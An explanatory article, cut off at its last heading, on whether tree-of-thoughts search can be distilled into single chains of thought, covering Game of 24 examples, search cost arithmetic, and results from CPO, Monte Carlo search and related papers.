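# Can tree search over reasoning steps be distilled into a single chain of thought, and would that make it cheap enough to scale?

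## What does it mean to distil a tree of thoughts into a chain?

Distilling a tree of thoughts into a chain means training a language model to reach, in one line of reasoning, answers that it could previously reach only by searching through many alternatives. The search works very well on some problems, but it takes far more computing than a single line of reasoning. If training can replace the search, most of that computing is done once, during training, instead of again for every hard question.

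A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, one token is picked, and the process repeats. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so the length of a model's output is a fair first measure of what an answer costs. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers also call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step.

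A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes as one continuous sequence before its answer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) write the problem as *x*, the steps as *z*₁ to *z*ₙ and the answer as *y*. The model draws each step *z*ᵢ from a probability distribution that depends on *x* and the earlier steps, then draws *y* given *x* and all the steps. This procedure does not compare *z*ᵢ with alternative steps. The model may reconsider a step later in the chain, but no outside program prompts it to.

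### One puzzle as a chain and as a tree

The Game of 24 gives the player four numbers, each to be used exactly once, and asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13, the example that Yao and colleagues use. Each step combines two of the remaining numbers into one, so three steps finish the game. A successful chain runs:

13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Finally, 4 × 6 = 24.

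Suppose the chain opens with 4 + 9 = 13 instead. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24, but the model will usually write the remaining two steps anyway. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of the chains written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had already failed after the first step.

A tree of thoughts puts a program around the model that makes it consider several steps at each point. The program has a generator, which is the model prompted to propose possible next steps, and an evaluator, which scores the resulting partial solutions. In this method the evaluator is the same model under a different prompt. A search algorithm then decides which partial solutions to extend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the vocabulary that is now standard: the root of the tree is the problem, each node is a partial solution, each edge is one reasoning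 step, and the leaves are complete solutions. The branching factor is the number of next steps tried at each node, and the depth is the number of steps from problem to answer. Here is a small tree for the same four numbers, with a branching factor of two and a depth of three:

- 4, 9, 10, 13
  - 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13). Dead end.
  - 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13). Keep.
    - 13 − 6 = 7 (left: 7, 9). Dead end.
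    - 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 6). Keep.
      - 4 + 6 = 10. Wrong.
      - 4 × 6 = 24. Solved.

The evaluator is meant to identify dead ends early. In the paper's illustration, the model is given 10, 13 and 13, tries two combinations, gets 39 and 36, and judges the numbers too big. This doesn't prove that 24 is out of reach, since most combinations are left untried, but the judgement happens to be correct, and the search only needs judgements that are right fairly often.

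Yao and colleagues used two search algorithms. At each level of breadth-first search, the program extends every surviving partial solution, scores the extensions and keeps the best *b*. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch towards an answer. If the evaluator's score drops below a threshold, the program returns to the parent node and tries the next branch. For the Game of 24, they used breadth-first search with *b* of up to five and prompted the model three times to rate each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

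A verifier, unlike an evaluator, checks finished answers. For this game, a few lines of code can check that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. Test suites do the same for programs, and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics. Other tasks have no comparable verifier. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages that had to end in given sentences, they relied on GPT-4's own scores and on human readers. The readers preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain's in 21.

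### What the tree added

The test set was 100 relatively hard games from a website that ranks games by how long people take to solve them. The experiments date from May 2023, so the results are old, but they are still the clearest demonstration of what search can add to a fixed model.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
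| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The 4% is pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and the 49% is pass@100, the share solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Reaching 49% requires a verifier to pick out a correct attempt. Majority voting needs no verifier but got only 9%, because correct answers were too rare to win the vote.

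A tree search that keeps one candidate per step follows a single line of reasoning, as a chain does, but at each step the model first proposes several continuations and then judges them. That alone raises the success rate from 4% to 45%, and keeping five candidates per step raises it further.

Taking the best of 100 chains solved 49% of the games. If each chain had the same 4% chance on every game, 100 attempts would have solved about 98% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). So the chance of success varied widely between games, and on about half of them GPT-4 failed all 100 times. The wider tree solved 74 of the same 100 games, including at least 25 that none of the chains had solved. This matters for distillation because the model would gain little from training on solutions it would soon have found without the search.

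Yao and colleagues also varied which model proposed steps and which judged them. Tree search solved 19% of games when the weaker GPT-3.5 did both, 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 judged, and 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 judged. They conclude that generating steps is the bottleneck in this game. That is mildly encouraging for distillation, which works by improving the policy that proposes steps.

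On other tasks, the evaluator can be the weak point. On 5 × 5 crosswords, depth-first tree search got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for a chain, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. But the evaluator sometimes rejected correct words because GPT-4 did not recognise them. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling. Without pruning, the search found full solutions to three puzzles that it had missed with pruning, although it did worse overall. Training a model on the results of such searches also trains it on the evaluator's mistakes, unless a verifier catches them.

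Tree search also helps little on some tasks. GPT-4 went from 86% with a chain to 90% with a tree on grade-school word problems, and from 82% to 83% on a set of questions limited by factual knowledge, where branching can't supply facts the model lacks.

The gap between chain and tree on the Game of 24 persisted after GPT-4. *MDToC* (2025), a paper on a rival prompting method, reports 9% for the later GPT-4o with a chain and 88% with a tree. Developers then trained reasoning models to write long chains before answering. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reports 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek R1. That test used different games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that a model could now score well above 4% without an external tree program. Researchers still use the puzzle to test search methods, and *Caterpillar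 of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with a leaner search than the original tree.

### How the question arose

The 2023 method improved GPT-4's results without further training, but it used many more tokens. Yao and colleagues estimated that it needed 5 to 100 times as many as a chain. They suggested that training models on this kind of deliberation might be worth trying.

Distillation is training a model to produce directly what a process using more compute produced. Here that process is a search, often by the same model. In a side discussion on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with the risks of AI, commenters asked whether distillation could reduce the compute enough for search to scale. They were commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay in which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that his field had drifted towards easy problems. The subject came up because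 OpenAI had recently released its o-series of reasoning models and readers were guessing how far such methods would go.

One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* predicted that search would work well on problems whose answers are easy to verify and whose training data are easy to get, and would not work on others. The commenter expected that a moderate amount of drudgery could achieve superhuman performance in mathematics and programming, but gave only a 50/50 chance of seeing it on benchmarks by 2028. The commenter also expected costs to fall surprisingly fast. They admitted that this was untested and called it their main disagreement with another user, Thane Ruthenis.

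The reply, apparently from Ruthenis, conceded that costs might fall quickly. A developer could have a model build big trees of thoughts, distil them into single chains, and use the more competent model that results to build the next trees, on problems one layer harder. If this iterated distillation works, each round of training makes the next round's searches affordable. If it works poorly, the costs of training and use grow exponentially with the number of layers of difficulty. Neither side had measurements, and a further comment accepted that the answer was several years away.

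### Teaching the path or teaching the search

The sketch leaves open what the model should learn from a tree. Suppose the small tree above is to become a training example. One option is to keep the successful path and discard everything else:

10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13); 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 6); 4 × 6 = 24.

The other is to write out the search trace, dead ends included, as one sequence:

4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13), too big, go back; 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13); 13 − 6 = 7 (left: 7, 9), no good, go back; 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 6); 4 × 6 = 24.

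Both chains come from the tree, but they train different skills. A model trained on successful paths has to write 10 − 4 first without having tried anything else. It needs something like a chess player's ability to spot a good move. If it learns this, it saves as much computation as possible, because the answer no longer includes any search. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Chain of Preference Optimization*. They train a model to favour, at each step, what a tree search favoured, and report that an ordinary chain then matches or beats the tree without the tree's extra computation at inference.

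A model trained on traces learns to try a step, notice that it fails, return and try another. It doesn't need to guess right immediately, so the method might still work on problems where nothing on the surface indicates the right first step. But the model still has to generate the tokens for the search. Even in this toy case, the trace has five equations and the path has three, and a realistic tree would have many more dead ends. The developer can hope for a more efficient search, with fewer wasted branches and no separate prompts for proposing and judging steps. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trains a model on complete search trees, including failed attempts, with special tokens to mark the branches, so that the model explores several paths within a single run.

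A claim that a chain replaces tree search can mean either that the model no longer searches or that it searches within the text of the chain. These two options require very different amounts of compute.

### What would count as cheap enough

The narrowest test compares how much inference compute the distilled chain and the tree use per answer, on the same problems and at the same accuracy. The accuracy condition matters because a chain that uses a fiftieth of the compute but solves half as many problems has not replaced the tree.

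Cost including training adds what the developer spent on training and on every search run to produce training examples, including the failed ones. If that total is *F* and the model goes on to answer *N* questions, each answer costs as much as generating a chain, plus *F*/*N*. Distillation is cheaper than running a new search for each question once *N* exceeds *F* divided by the amount a chain saves over a search. That threshold is easy to reach with millions of similar questions, but hard to reach for a research problem that needs solving only once, unless what the model learned carries over to other problems.

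Growth with difficulty is how both of those costs change as problems get longer and harder. The two futures in the LessWrong exchange differ on this point. A distilled chain could use far less compute than a tree on today's problems, and within a week save as much compute as its training used, yet the compute needed could still multiply with every further step of depth. For the cycle to scale, a model that has learned from one layer of problems must be able to search the next layer with about the same compute as before.

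## Why does tree search cost so much, and when does the cost explode?

A developer pays for every partial solution that a search generates, including those that don't lead to an answer. How quickly the cost grows with depth depends on how early the search drops them.

### From trying everything to retrying one step

The simplest tree search tries every option. If each node has *m* possible next steps and an answer takes *d* steps, the full tree has *m*ᵈ complete solutions. In the Game of 24, the first step combines two of the four numbers. There are six possible pairs and six ways to combine each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first steps. There are then 18 options for the second step and 6 for the third, which makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play a game. An ordinary computer program can try them all in a moment. But with five options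 per step, a ten-step problem has about 9.8 million complete solutions, and a 50-step problem has about 9 × 10³⁴.

Reasoning in words branches far more widely than arithmetic. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) estimates the number of possible next steps as roughly the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the step's length in tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a step of ten tokens, that is 10⁵⁰. No program can list them all, so the search samples a few from the model, and the developer chooses how many. Even the best evaluator can then pick the right step only if the model proposes it. If that step has an 80% chance of appearing in one sample, five independent samples will include it 99.97% of the time. If it has a 20% chance, five samples will miss it about a third of the time.

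Pruning limits how wide the tree can grow. If a breadth-first search keeps at most *b* partial solutions per level and generates *m* extensions of each, it generates *m* × min(*b*, *m*ᵗ) candidate steps at level *t*, counting from zero (Li, 2026, *Chain-in-Tree*). The number of partial solutions grows exponentially until it reaches *b*, and every level after that generates *b* × *m* steps. With five extensions of each partial solution and at most five kept per level, a 50-step search generates 5 + 49 × 25 = 1,230 steps. Evaluating the candidates takes additional computation, but that also grows only in proportion to depth.

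But the search finds an answer only if at least one surviving branch at every level can still lead to one. Suppose the evaluator keeps a good branch with probability *q* at each level. The chance of keeping one through all 50 levels is *q*⁵⁰, which is 61% when *q* is 99%, about 8% when it is 95%, and 0.5% when it is 90%. If the developer repeats the search until it succeeds, the expected total rises from 1,230 steps to about 2,000, 16,000 and 240,000 respectively. The expected number of repeats now grows exponentially with depth, instead of the width of the tree. Repeating also helps only when the mistakes vary from run to run, and a model that treats "agend" as a misspelling will probably do so every time.

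A developer who has a verifier can also skip the tree and have the model write whole chains until one passes. If each of *d* steps is right with probability *p* and one wrong step ruins the chain, a chain succeeds with probability *p*ᵈ, and the first success takes 1/*p*ᵈ chains on average. At 80% per step and 50 steps, that is about 70,000 chains, or 3.5 million steps. A batch of 70,000 chains has only a 63% chance of containing a success.

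At 95% per step, the average falls to 13 chains. Improving each step by 15 percentage points cuts the work by a factor of about 5,400 because the gain compounds over 50 steps. A better policy therefore helps more than any plausible increase in the search budget.

The procedure that needs the least compute uses a checker that detects every bad step as soon as the model writes it, so the model repeats only that step instead of the whole chain. Each step takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the whole problem takes *d*/*p*, and doubling its length only doubles the number of attempts. The total is about 63 attempts when *p* is 80% and 53 when it is 95%.

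These formulas assume that all steps are equally hard and independent, and that a model never notices its own mistake later in a chain. They also describe a single problem, but *p* differs between problems, so an average success rate hides some that the model almost never solves. The perfect checker is the least realistic assumption. In the earlier example, 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic but leaves no way to win the game. Likewise, a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid without showing that it brings the proof any closer to completion. To reject every dead end immediately, a checker would have to determine which positions are still solvable, which is most of the difficulty of a hard problem.

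### What the original tree cost

The experiments on the Game of 24 show what a shallow search costs. Yao and colleagues report these averages per game, at OpenAI's prices in 2023:

| Method, with GPT-4 | Tokens generated | Tokens in prompts | Cost | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
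| Tree keeping five candidates | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

One chain is about 67 tokens long, so the tree generated about 82 times as many. The ratio was much lower on the short-passage task, where the program sampled five plans and then five passages. There, the tree generated about 4,000 tokens and cost $0.32, while a single chain generated about 900 and cost $0.07. These two ratios are near the ends of the 5-to-100-fold range mentioned earlier.

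The tree generated fewer tokens than 100 chains and solved about 50% more games. The paper lists a higher dollar cost for the tree, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the token counts. At the prices implied by the other two rows, the tree would cost about $0.38, half the printed figure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The implementation also missed some obvious savings. For instance, it didn't stop when it found a solution, and Yao and colleagues suggest early stopping as one way to make the method cheaper.

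These trees were at most three steps deep. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, gives depths of 8 to 20 as typical for mathematics. Most of these later systems use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which mainly explores branches that have scored well or that it has tried little. Each pass down the tree is called a rollout, and its result updates the scores along the path. The survey lists 16 to 128 rollouts per problem as usual in mathematics and 16 to 64 in programming.

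Searches also take longer to run. Li cites a 2024 finding by Ziru Chen and colleagues that tree-search methods are often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods that prompt a model repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues also measured a latency gap when they tested *Chain of Preference Optimization*. Part of the delay comes from the extra tokens, and the rest comes from waiting for the evaluator to score each batch of steps before the search can continue.

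### What a weak evaluator does to the search

Any real evaluator falls somewhere between the perfect step checker and no checker at all. To see how the cost changes in between, suppose that a checker accepts every right step but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. A verifier rejects the finished chain if it contains a mistake, and the model starts again. Of the steps that the checker accepts, the share that are right is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For a 50-step problem, the expected number of step attempts works out as follows:

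| Wrong steps that the checker lets through | Policy right 80% of the time | Policy right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 53 |
| One in ten | 210 | 68 |
| Half | 20,000 | 190 |
| All | 3,500,000 | 650 |

With the weaker policy, the compute needed for the search depends almost entirely on the checker. If the checker misses one error in ten, the search still needs little compute, but if it misses half, the search needs about 300 times as much as with perfect checking. Bad checking matters much less with the stronger policy, which needs fewer attempts with a checker that misses half of all errors than the weaker policy needs with one that misses one in ten.

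If the policy's accuracy per step stays fixed, however, longer problems require many more chains. With 95% accuracy per step and no step checker, the number of chains rises from 13 for 50 steps to 169 for 100 steps. To stay at 13, the policy would need to get 97.5% of steps right at 100 steps and 98.7% at 200. Iterated distillation would therefore have to halve the error rate per step each time the length doubles, which is a demanding target.

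The crossword experiment shows the effect of an evaluator's mistakes. Yao and colleagues had no verifier for the finished puzzles, so their program submitted the deepest board it had explored. It solved 4 puzzles, but would have solved 7 if it had submitted the best board it had reached. In the other three, the search had found the solution and the program submitted a different board. Pruning had discarded some correct words, but turning it off didn't help overall. The share of correct words fell to 41.5%, as the search used more of its 100 steps on hopeless boards. Without pruning, the program found complete solutions to four puzzles but submitted only one of them.

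So with a weak evaluator, strict pruning discards good branches, and loose pruning uses up the budget on bad ones. This fits Wei and colleagues' advice to use tree search mainly for tasks where a program can reliably check the final answer, such as mathematics and programming. For questions that require looking up documents, where answers can be only partly checked, they list typical depths of 3 to 5.

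### Making the tree itself cheaper

If tree search used little enough compute, there would be less need to distill it into the model. Three recent proposals try to reduce that compute in different ways. The test for each is whether it slows the growth of compute with search depth or only reduces compute by a constant factor.

Li observes that most steps in a solution are routine. An ordinary tree search still branches at all of them. *Chain-in-Tree* adds a check before each expansion. If the next step looks routine, the model writes it once and moves on, so the search branches only where the step looks uncertain. In one version, a language model does this check directly. In another, the model proposes several next steps, and the program branches if fewer than half of them agree.

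Li tested both versions on the first 100 problems of two sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and Math500 (competition problems), and reports that direct judgement cuts tokens, model calls and running time by 75 to 85%. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 79% of the Math500 problems right with a chain and 87% with a full tree of thoughts. With branching only where needed, it got 86% right and generated 79% fewer tokens than with the full tree. On GSM8K the chain already scored 96% and the full tree 98%, so nearly all of the branching there was unnecessary. The 75 to 85% range is somewhat generous, because direct judgement saved only about 40% in the least favourable setting, a smaller model on Math500. The version based on agreement was less stable, and in one case it generated 81% more tokens.

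The savings also depend on the judge. In that smaller-model test, Meta's LLaMA3-8B did the reasoning, and Li varied which model decided when to branch:

| LLaMA3-8B on Math500 | Correct | Tokens saved against the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 39% | – |
| Branching where Qwen3-32B judged it necessary | 36% | 38% |
| One chain | 34% | – |
| Branching where LLaMA3-8B judged it necessary | 27% | 70% |

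The weak judge saved more because it let the search skip branching at steps that needed it, and the result was worse than a plain chain. The seven-point gap could be partly luck, since there were only 100 problems. The same judge did less damage in a Monte Carlo search, where accuracy fell from 39% to 36%. Still, Li finds across methods that poor judgement about when to branch can cancel the benefit of the search.

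*Chain-in-Tree* affects growth differently depending on the search it modifies. In a pruned tree, where computation already grows linearly with depth, it makes that growth slower. It would help a full tree more, because only the uncertain steps would multiply the number of branches. If 10 steps out of 50 are uncertain and each has five options, the tree has 5¹⁰ complete solutions, about 9.8 million, instead of 5⁵⁰. The number still grows exponentially as long as longer problems contain more uncertain steps. Li also proves that direct judgement never increases the number of times the search asks the model for steps, though the proof doesn't count the calls to the judge.

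*Breaking the Reward Barrier* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPEX, a system designed to reduce the time a tree search spends waiting. In a breadth-first search, short branches wait until the longest one at their level is finished and scored. A Monte Carlo search has to score one path before it can choose the next. SPEX predicts which branches the search will choose and begins extending them before the scores arrive. The predictions are often good because in a Monte Carlo search the scores change little from one rollout to the next. SPEX also stops a search early once the leading answer's total score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's.

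SPEX made depth-first methods, among which Zhong and colleagues count Monte Carlo search, 1.8 to 3 times faster and breadth-first methods 1.2 to 1.9 times faster, with about the same accuracy. It mostly saves time rather than computation. When a graphics processor handles only a few branches at once, it spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so extra branches add little time. The benefit shrinks when the processors are already busy serving many users. Wrong predictions add work, and only early stopping reduces the number of nodes, for a speedup of about 1.2 times. A threefold speedup helps someone waiting for an answer, but adding one step of depth to a full tree with five options per step would more than cancel it.

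The third proposal does come with a mathematical bound on the size of the search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) drops the separate evaluator and uses the probabilities the model already assigns to its own steps. It adapts Levin tree search, a 2018 algorithm. The method scores each partial solution by dividing its depth by the probability of the whole path so far, and always extends the one with the lowest score. Depth-first search can waste its computation exploring everything beneath a bad first step, whereas here the score of an unpromising path keeps rising until the search switches to another.

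The bound follows from the order in which the search extends nodes. Let *c* be the lowest ratio of depth to probability among the finished answers in the tree. Every node that the search extends before reaching that answer has a ratio of at most *c*, so its depth is at most *c* times its probability. The number of nodes extended can't exceed the sum of the depths of the explored paths, which is at most *c* because the probabilities of separate paths add up to at most one.

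At equal budgets, the method matched or beat depth-first search in all 28 combinations of task and model in the main comparison. The largest gain was on a set of logic puzzles, where the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 49% to 70%. But accuracy still fell steeply as problems required more steps. On a planning task that involves rearranging stacked blocks, the same Llama model solved 33% of two-step problems, 18% of six-step problems and 6.5% of twelve-step problems. Pendurkar and Sharon capped the number of steps each search could generate, so the harder problems led to more failures rather than more computation.

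The bound also grows exponentially with depth. If the model assigns a probability of 80% to each of the 50 steps in a finished answer, *c* is 50/0.8⁵⁰, or 3.5 million nodes, as many steps as in 70,000 whole chains. At 95% per step, *c* is 650. The bound applies to reaching any finished answer, right or wrong. A search may well finish far below the bound, because many paths share their early steps. But for a problem of a given depth, the bound falls quickly only if the model assigns a higher probability to the path that leads to the answer. Training can raise that probability, which is what distillation attempts to do.

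## How much survives when only the successful path is taught?

The simplest way to distil a search is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the paths that the search selected for a set of training questions. For a question *x* and a selected path *y*, fine-tuning minimises the loss −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole path. That probability is the product of the step probabilities, so the loss is a sum over the steps, and the least likely steps contribute most. If the model gives the first step, 10 − 4 = 6, a 5% chance and each of the next two steps an 80% chance, the first adds 3.0 to the loss and the others add 0.22 each. The training signal is therefore strongest at the step the model was least likely to produce without the search.

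### Fine-tuning on the selected path

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which alternates between searching and training on what the search found. The researchers ran a Monte Carlo search using a separately trained evaluator and LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta. They then fine-tuned the model on only the successful paths.

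Before this training, the model solved 41.4% of the test problems with a single chain of thought and 51.9% with the search. Afterwards it solved 47.9% with a single chain, which is about 60% of the improvement that the search gave. The original chain used 98 tokens per problem and the search used 561.

But the gain may not come from the search. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct answers from ordinary sampling, and it scored 47.5%. On these problems, the search found little that sampling would have missed. With about 500 tokens per problem, sampling several chains and using a trained scorer to choose one was already as accurate as the search.

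Tree search made more difference on a second task, in which GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, wrote replies and a reward model scored them. Each token was a step, and the search went up to 64 steps deep. The average reward was 0.39 without search and 2.22 with it. Training on the search's replies raised the average without search to 1.87, preserving about 80% of the gain from search. Training on the best ordinary samples raised it only to 1.16.

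### Learning from the rejected steps

Fine-tuning on only the successful path ignores the many steps that the search produced but didn't select. Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO), a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses those steps as negative examples.

The program first builds a tree of thoughts for each training question. The model writes ten possible next steps for every surviving partial solution. It then explains whether each step helps to answer the question and labels it "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point). The program repeats this judgement, averages the scores and keeps the best five candidates. The search ends when a step contains a final answer. The program never checks that answer against a known solution, so the training signal comes entirely from the model's own judgement.

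Next, the program pairs each step on the selected path with its siblings, the other steps the model proposed at the same point. In the small tree for 4, 9, 10 and 13, this gives three pairs: 10 − 4 preferred to 4 + 9, 13 − 9 preferred to 13 − 6, and 4 × 6 preferred to 4 + 6. Ten candidates per step give many more pairs, and about 200 questions produced some 6,500.

Finally, the developer trains the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for teaching a model to prefer one text over another. For one pair, the loss is:

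*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*w* | *s*) / π₀(*w* | *s*)] − β log [π(*l* | *s*) / π₀(*l* | *s*)] )

Here *s* is the question with the steps so far, *w* is the selected step and *l* is the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction measures how much more likely the selected step has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected step. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to π₀.

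At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the selected step's probability from 20% to 40% and lowers the rejected one's from 30% to 15%, the loss falls to 0.626. According to *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), each pair's influence on the weights in DPO is proportional to one minus the value of σ, so it fades as the model learns the preference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it can fall even if both steps become less likely.

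### Why not compare whole paths?

Instead of using step-by-step pairs, a developer could train the model to prefer the whole selected path over another complete path. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found a problem when the two paths share a beginning. If both start with the text *p*, then one continues with *w* and the other with *l*, the log-probability of the first path is log π(*p* | *x*) + log π(*w* | *x*, *p*), and that of the second is log π(*p* | *x*) + log π(*l* | *x*, *p*). The loss depends on the difference, so the identical terms cancel and the pair contributes no gradient for *p*, the signal used to update the model's weights.

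In the paper's example, one path is "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 = 11" and the other is identical except that it ends in 15, so this pair trains only the final number. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the shared beginning made up 28% of the text on average. Training on pairs of whole paths gave worse results on Bamboogle than plain fine-tuning on the selected paths.

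The cancellation is exact, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure, since 72% of the text still receives a gradient. Comparing whole paths also makes every step of the losing path after the split less likely, including the sound ones. The paths may differ in length too, and *SteadyThought* (2026) points out that DPO is sensitive to large length differences because its loss isn't averaged over tokens. Comparing sibling steps reduces both problems, and each earlier step is compared in a pair of its own.

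CPO can train a model to avoid good steps. In the same puzzle, 13 − 9 = 4 is as good a first step as 10 − 4 = 6, because the two subtractions work in either order. But if the search proposed both and returned only the path that starts with 10 − 4, CPO would train the model to avoid 13 − 9. *FastMCTS* (2025) is stricter and counts a step as bad only if the search has tried it several times without ever reaching a correct answer.

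Evidence from robotics suggests that unselected steps can be worth teaching. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a planner that learned from every feasible step in the tree succeeded in 52.8% of later searches, compared with 32.3% for one that learned only from successful plans. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between rejecting all siblings and rejecting only those with low scores.

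### What the 2024 experiment found

Zhang and colleagues tested CPO on three small models from 2023 and seven datasets. Three of the datasets contain questions that require several facts, three contain claims to check, and one contains arithmetic word problems. The averages were:

| Model | Chain | Tree | Chain after fine-tuning on paths | Chain after CPO | Seconds per question, tree | Seconds per question, CPO |
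|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | about 36% | 39.1% | 38.3% | 40.9% | 1,749 | 38 |
| LLaMA2-13B | about 41% | 45.8% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 2,187 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | about 45% | 47.8% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 4,229 | 48 |

Fine-tuning on the selected paths kept a little under half of tree search's average advantage. CPO slightly outperformed tree search on average, and its chains were on average 57.5 times faster. At tree search's speed with LLaMA2-7B, searching 200 training questions takes about four days on one processor. The trained model saves that much time over roughly the next 200 questions, not counting the time spent on training.

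Two of the paper's examples suggest how a chain can outscore the search that taught it. Asked when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army, the model before CPO correctly gave the date Edgar Allan Poe enlisted, but then generated a question about when he died and gave that date as its answer. After CPO, it gave the date of death first and the enlistment date second, and answered correctly. In the other example, the model before CPO responded to a question about the nickname of the easternmost US state by discussing a scientist at MIT. A model can learn to stay on the question without learning to look ahead, and that habit applies to every question, whereas the tree's judgement varies from one question to the next.

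The results of mixing datasets fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B with CPO on all seven datasets together, its accuracy on Bamboogle rose from 32.0% to 35.2%, above the 33.6% from tree search. Plain fine-tuning did not improve with the mixture.

The averages are weaker evidence about distilling a powerful search, because the tree beat the plain chain by only three to five points, even though Zhang and colleagues had picked tasks on which the tree helped. That left little advantage to distil. The tree's biggest advantage was about eight points, with LLaMA2-13B on WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions requiring several facts. The chain scored about 28%, the tree 36.3% and CPO 30.3%, so CPO kept only about a quarter of the tree's gain. This is one result on at most 300 questions, where a gap of two or three points could be chance, but it is the case most like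 the searches a developer would want to distil.

These results come from one round of search and training. Zhang and colleagues tried further rounds only on Bamboogle, where accuracy peaked after the second.

### Where search gains tens of points

In the Game of 24, the original tree improved on a single chain by 70 points. Feng and colleagues found similarly large gains with much smaller models:

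| Task | Chain | Best single search |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 71.3% |
| Logic questions | 48.8% | 99.4% |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% | 98.8% |

The last column shows the best accuracy with one search per problem at the paper's main tree size. A wider tree raised the Game of 24 result to 80.7%.

These tasks would have been good tests of distillation. But Feng and colleagues ran their distillation experiment only on GSM8K and the reply-writing task, so their results don't show how much of a 50-point gain a single chain could retain.

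*Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, a 2026 blog post by at2005, reports a test on Countdown, a close relative of the Game of 24 in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target that changes from game to game. at2005 trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, using Monte Carlo search and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. According to *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of the post, accuracy without search rose from 3.1% to 11.3%. Reinforcement learning without a tree reached 8.4%, and training on the best of several samples reached 7.7%.

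The model learned something from tree search that it didn't learn from the other methods, although it still failed almost nine times in ten. The comparison favours tree search because, as at2005 acknowledges, the search used more compute to produce each training example. The blogger had started with GSM8K and switched to Countdown after finding little difference between the methods, which matches what Feng and colleagues found on GSM8K.

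Newer work on mathematics also reports modest gains. *DeepSearch* (2025) runs Monte Carlo search during reinforcement learning to find reasoning paths that ordinary sampling misses. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a summary page from DAIR.AI, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSearch model averaged 62.95% on six sets of mathematics problems, 1.25 points above a strong model of the same size. The comparison model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so tree search had less room to improve on it than on a model without that training.

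The type of search also matters, and a more elaborate search doesn't necessarily produce better training data. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), several teacher models build long chains of thought together, one step at a time, to train another model. With four chains per problem, beam search, which keeps the best few partial chains at each step, produced correct answers 93.1% of the time, against 89.6% for the more elaborate Monte Carlo search. The model trained on the beam search chains scored 79.6, compared with 75.8 for the one trained on the Monte Carlo chains.

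### Leaving out the path as well

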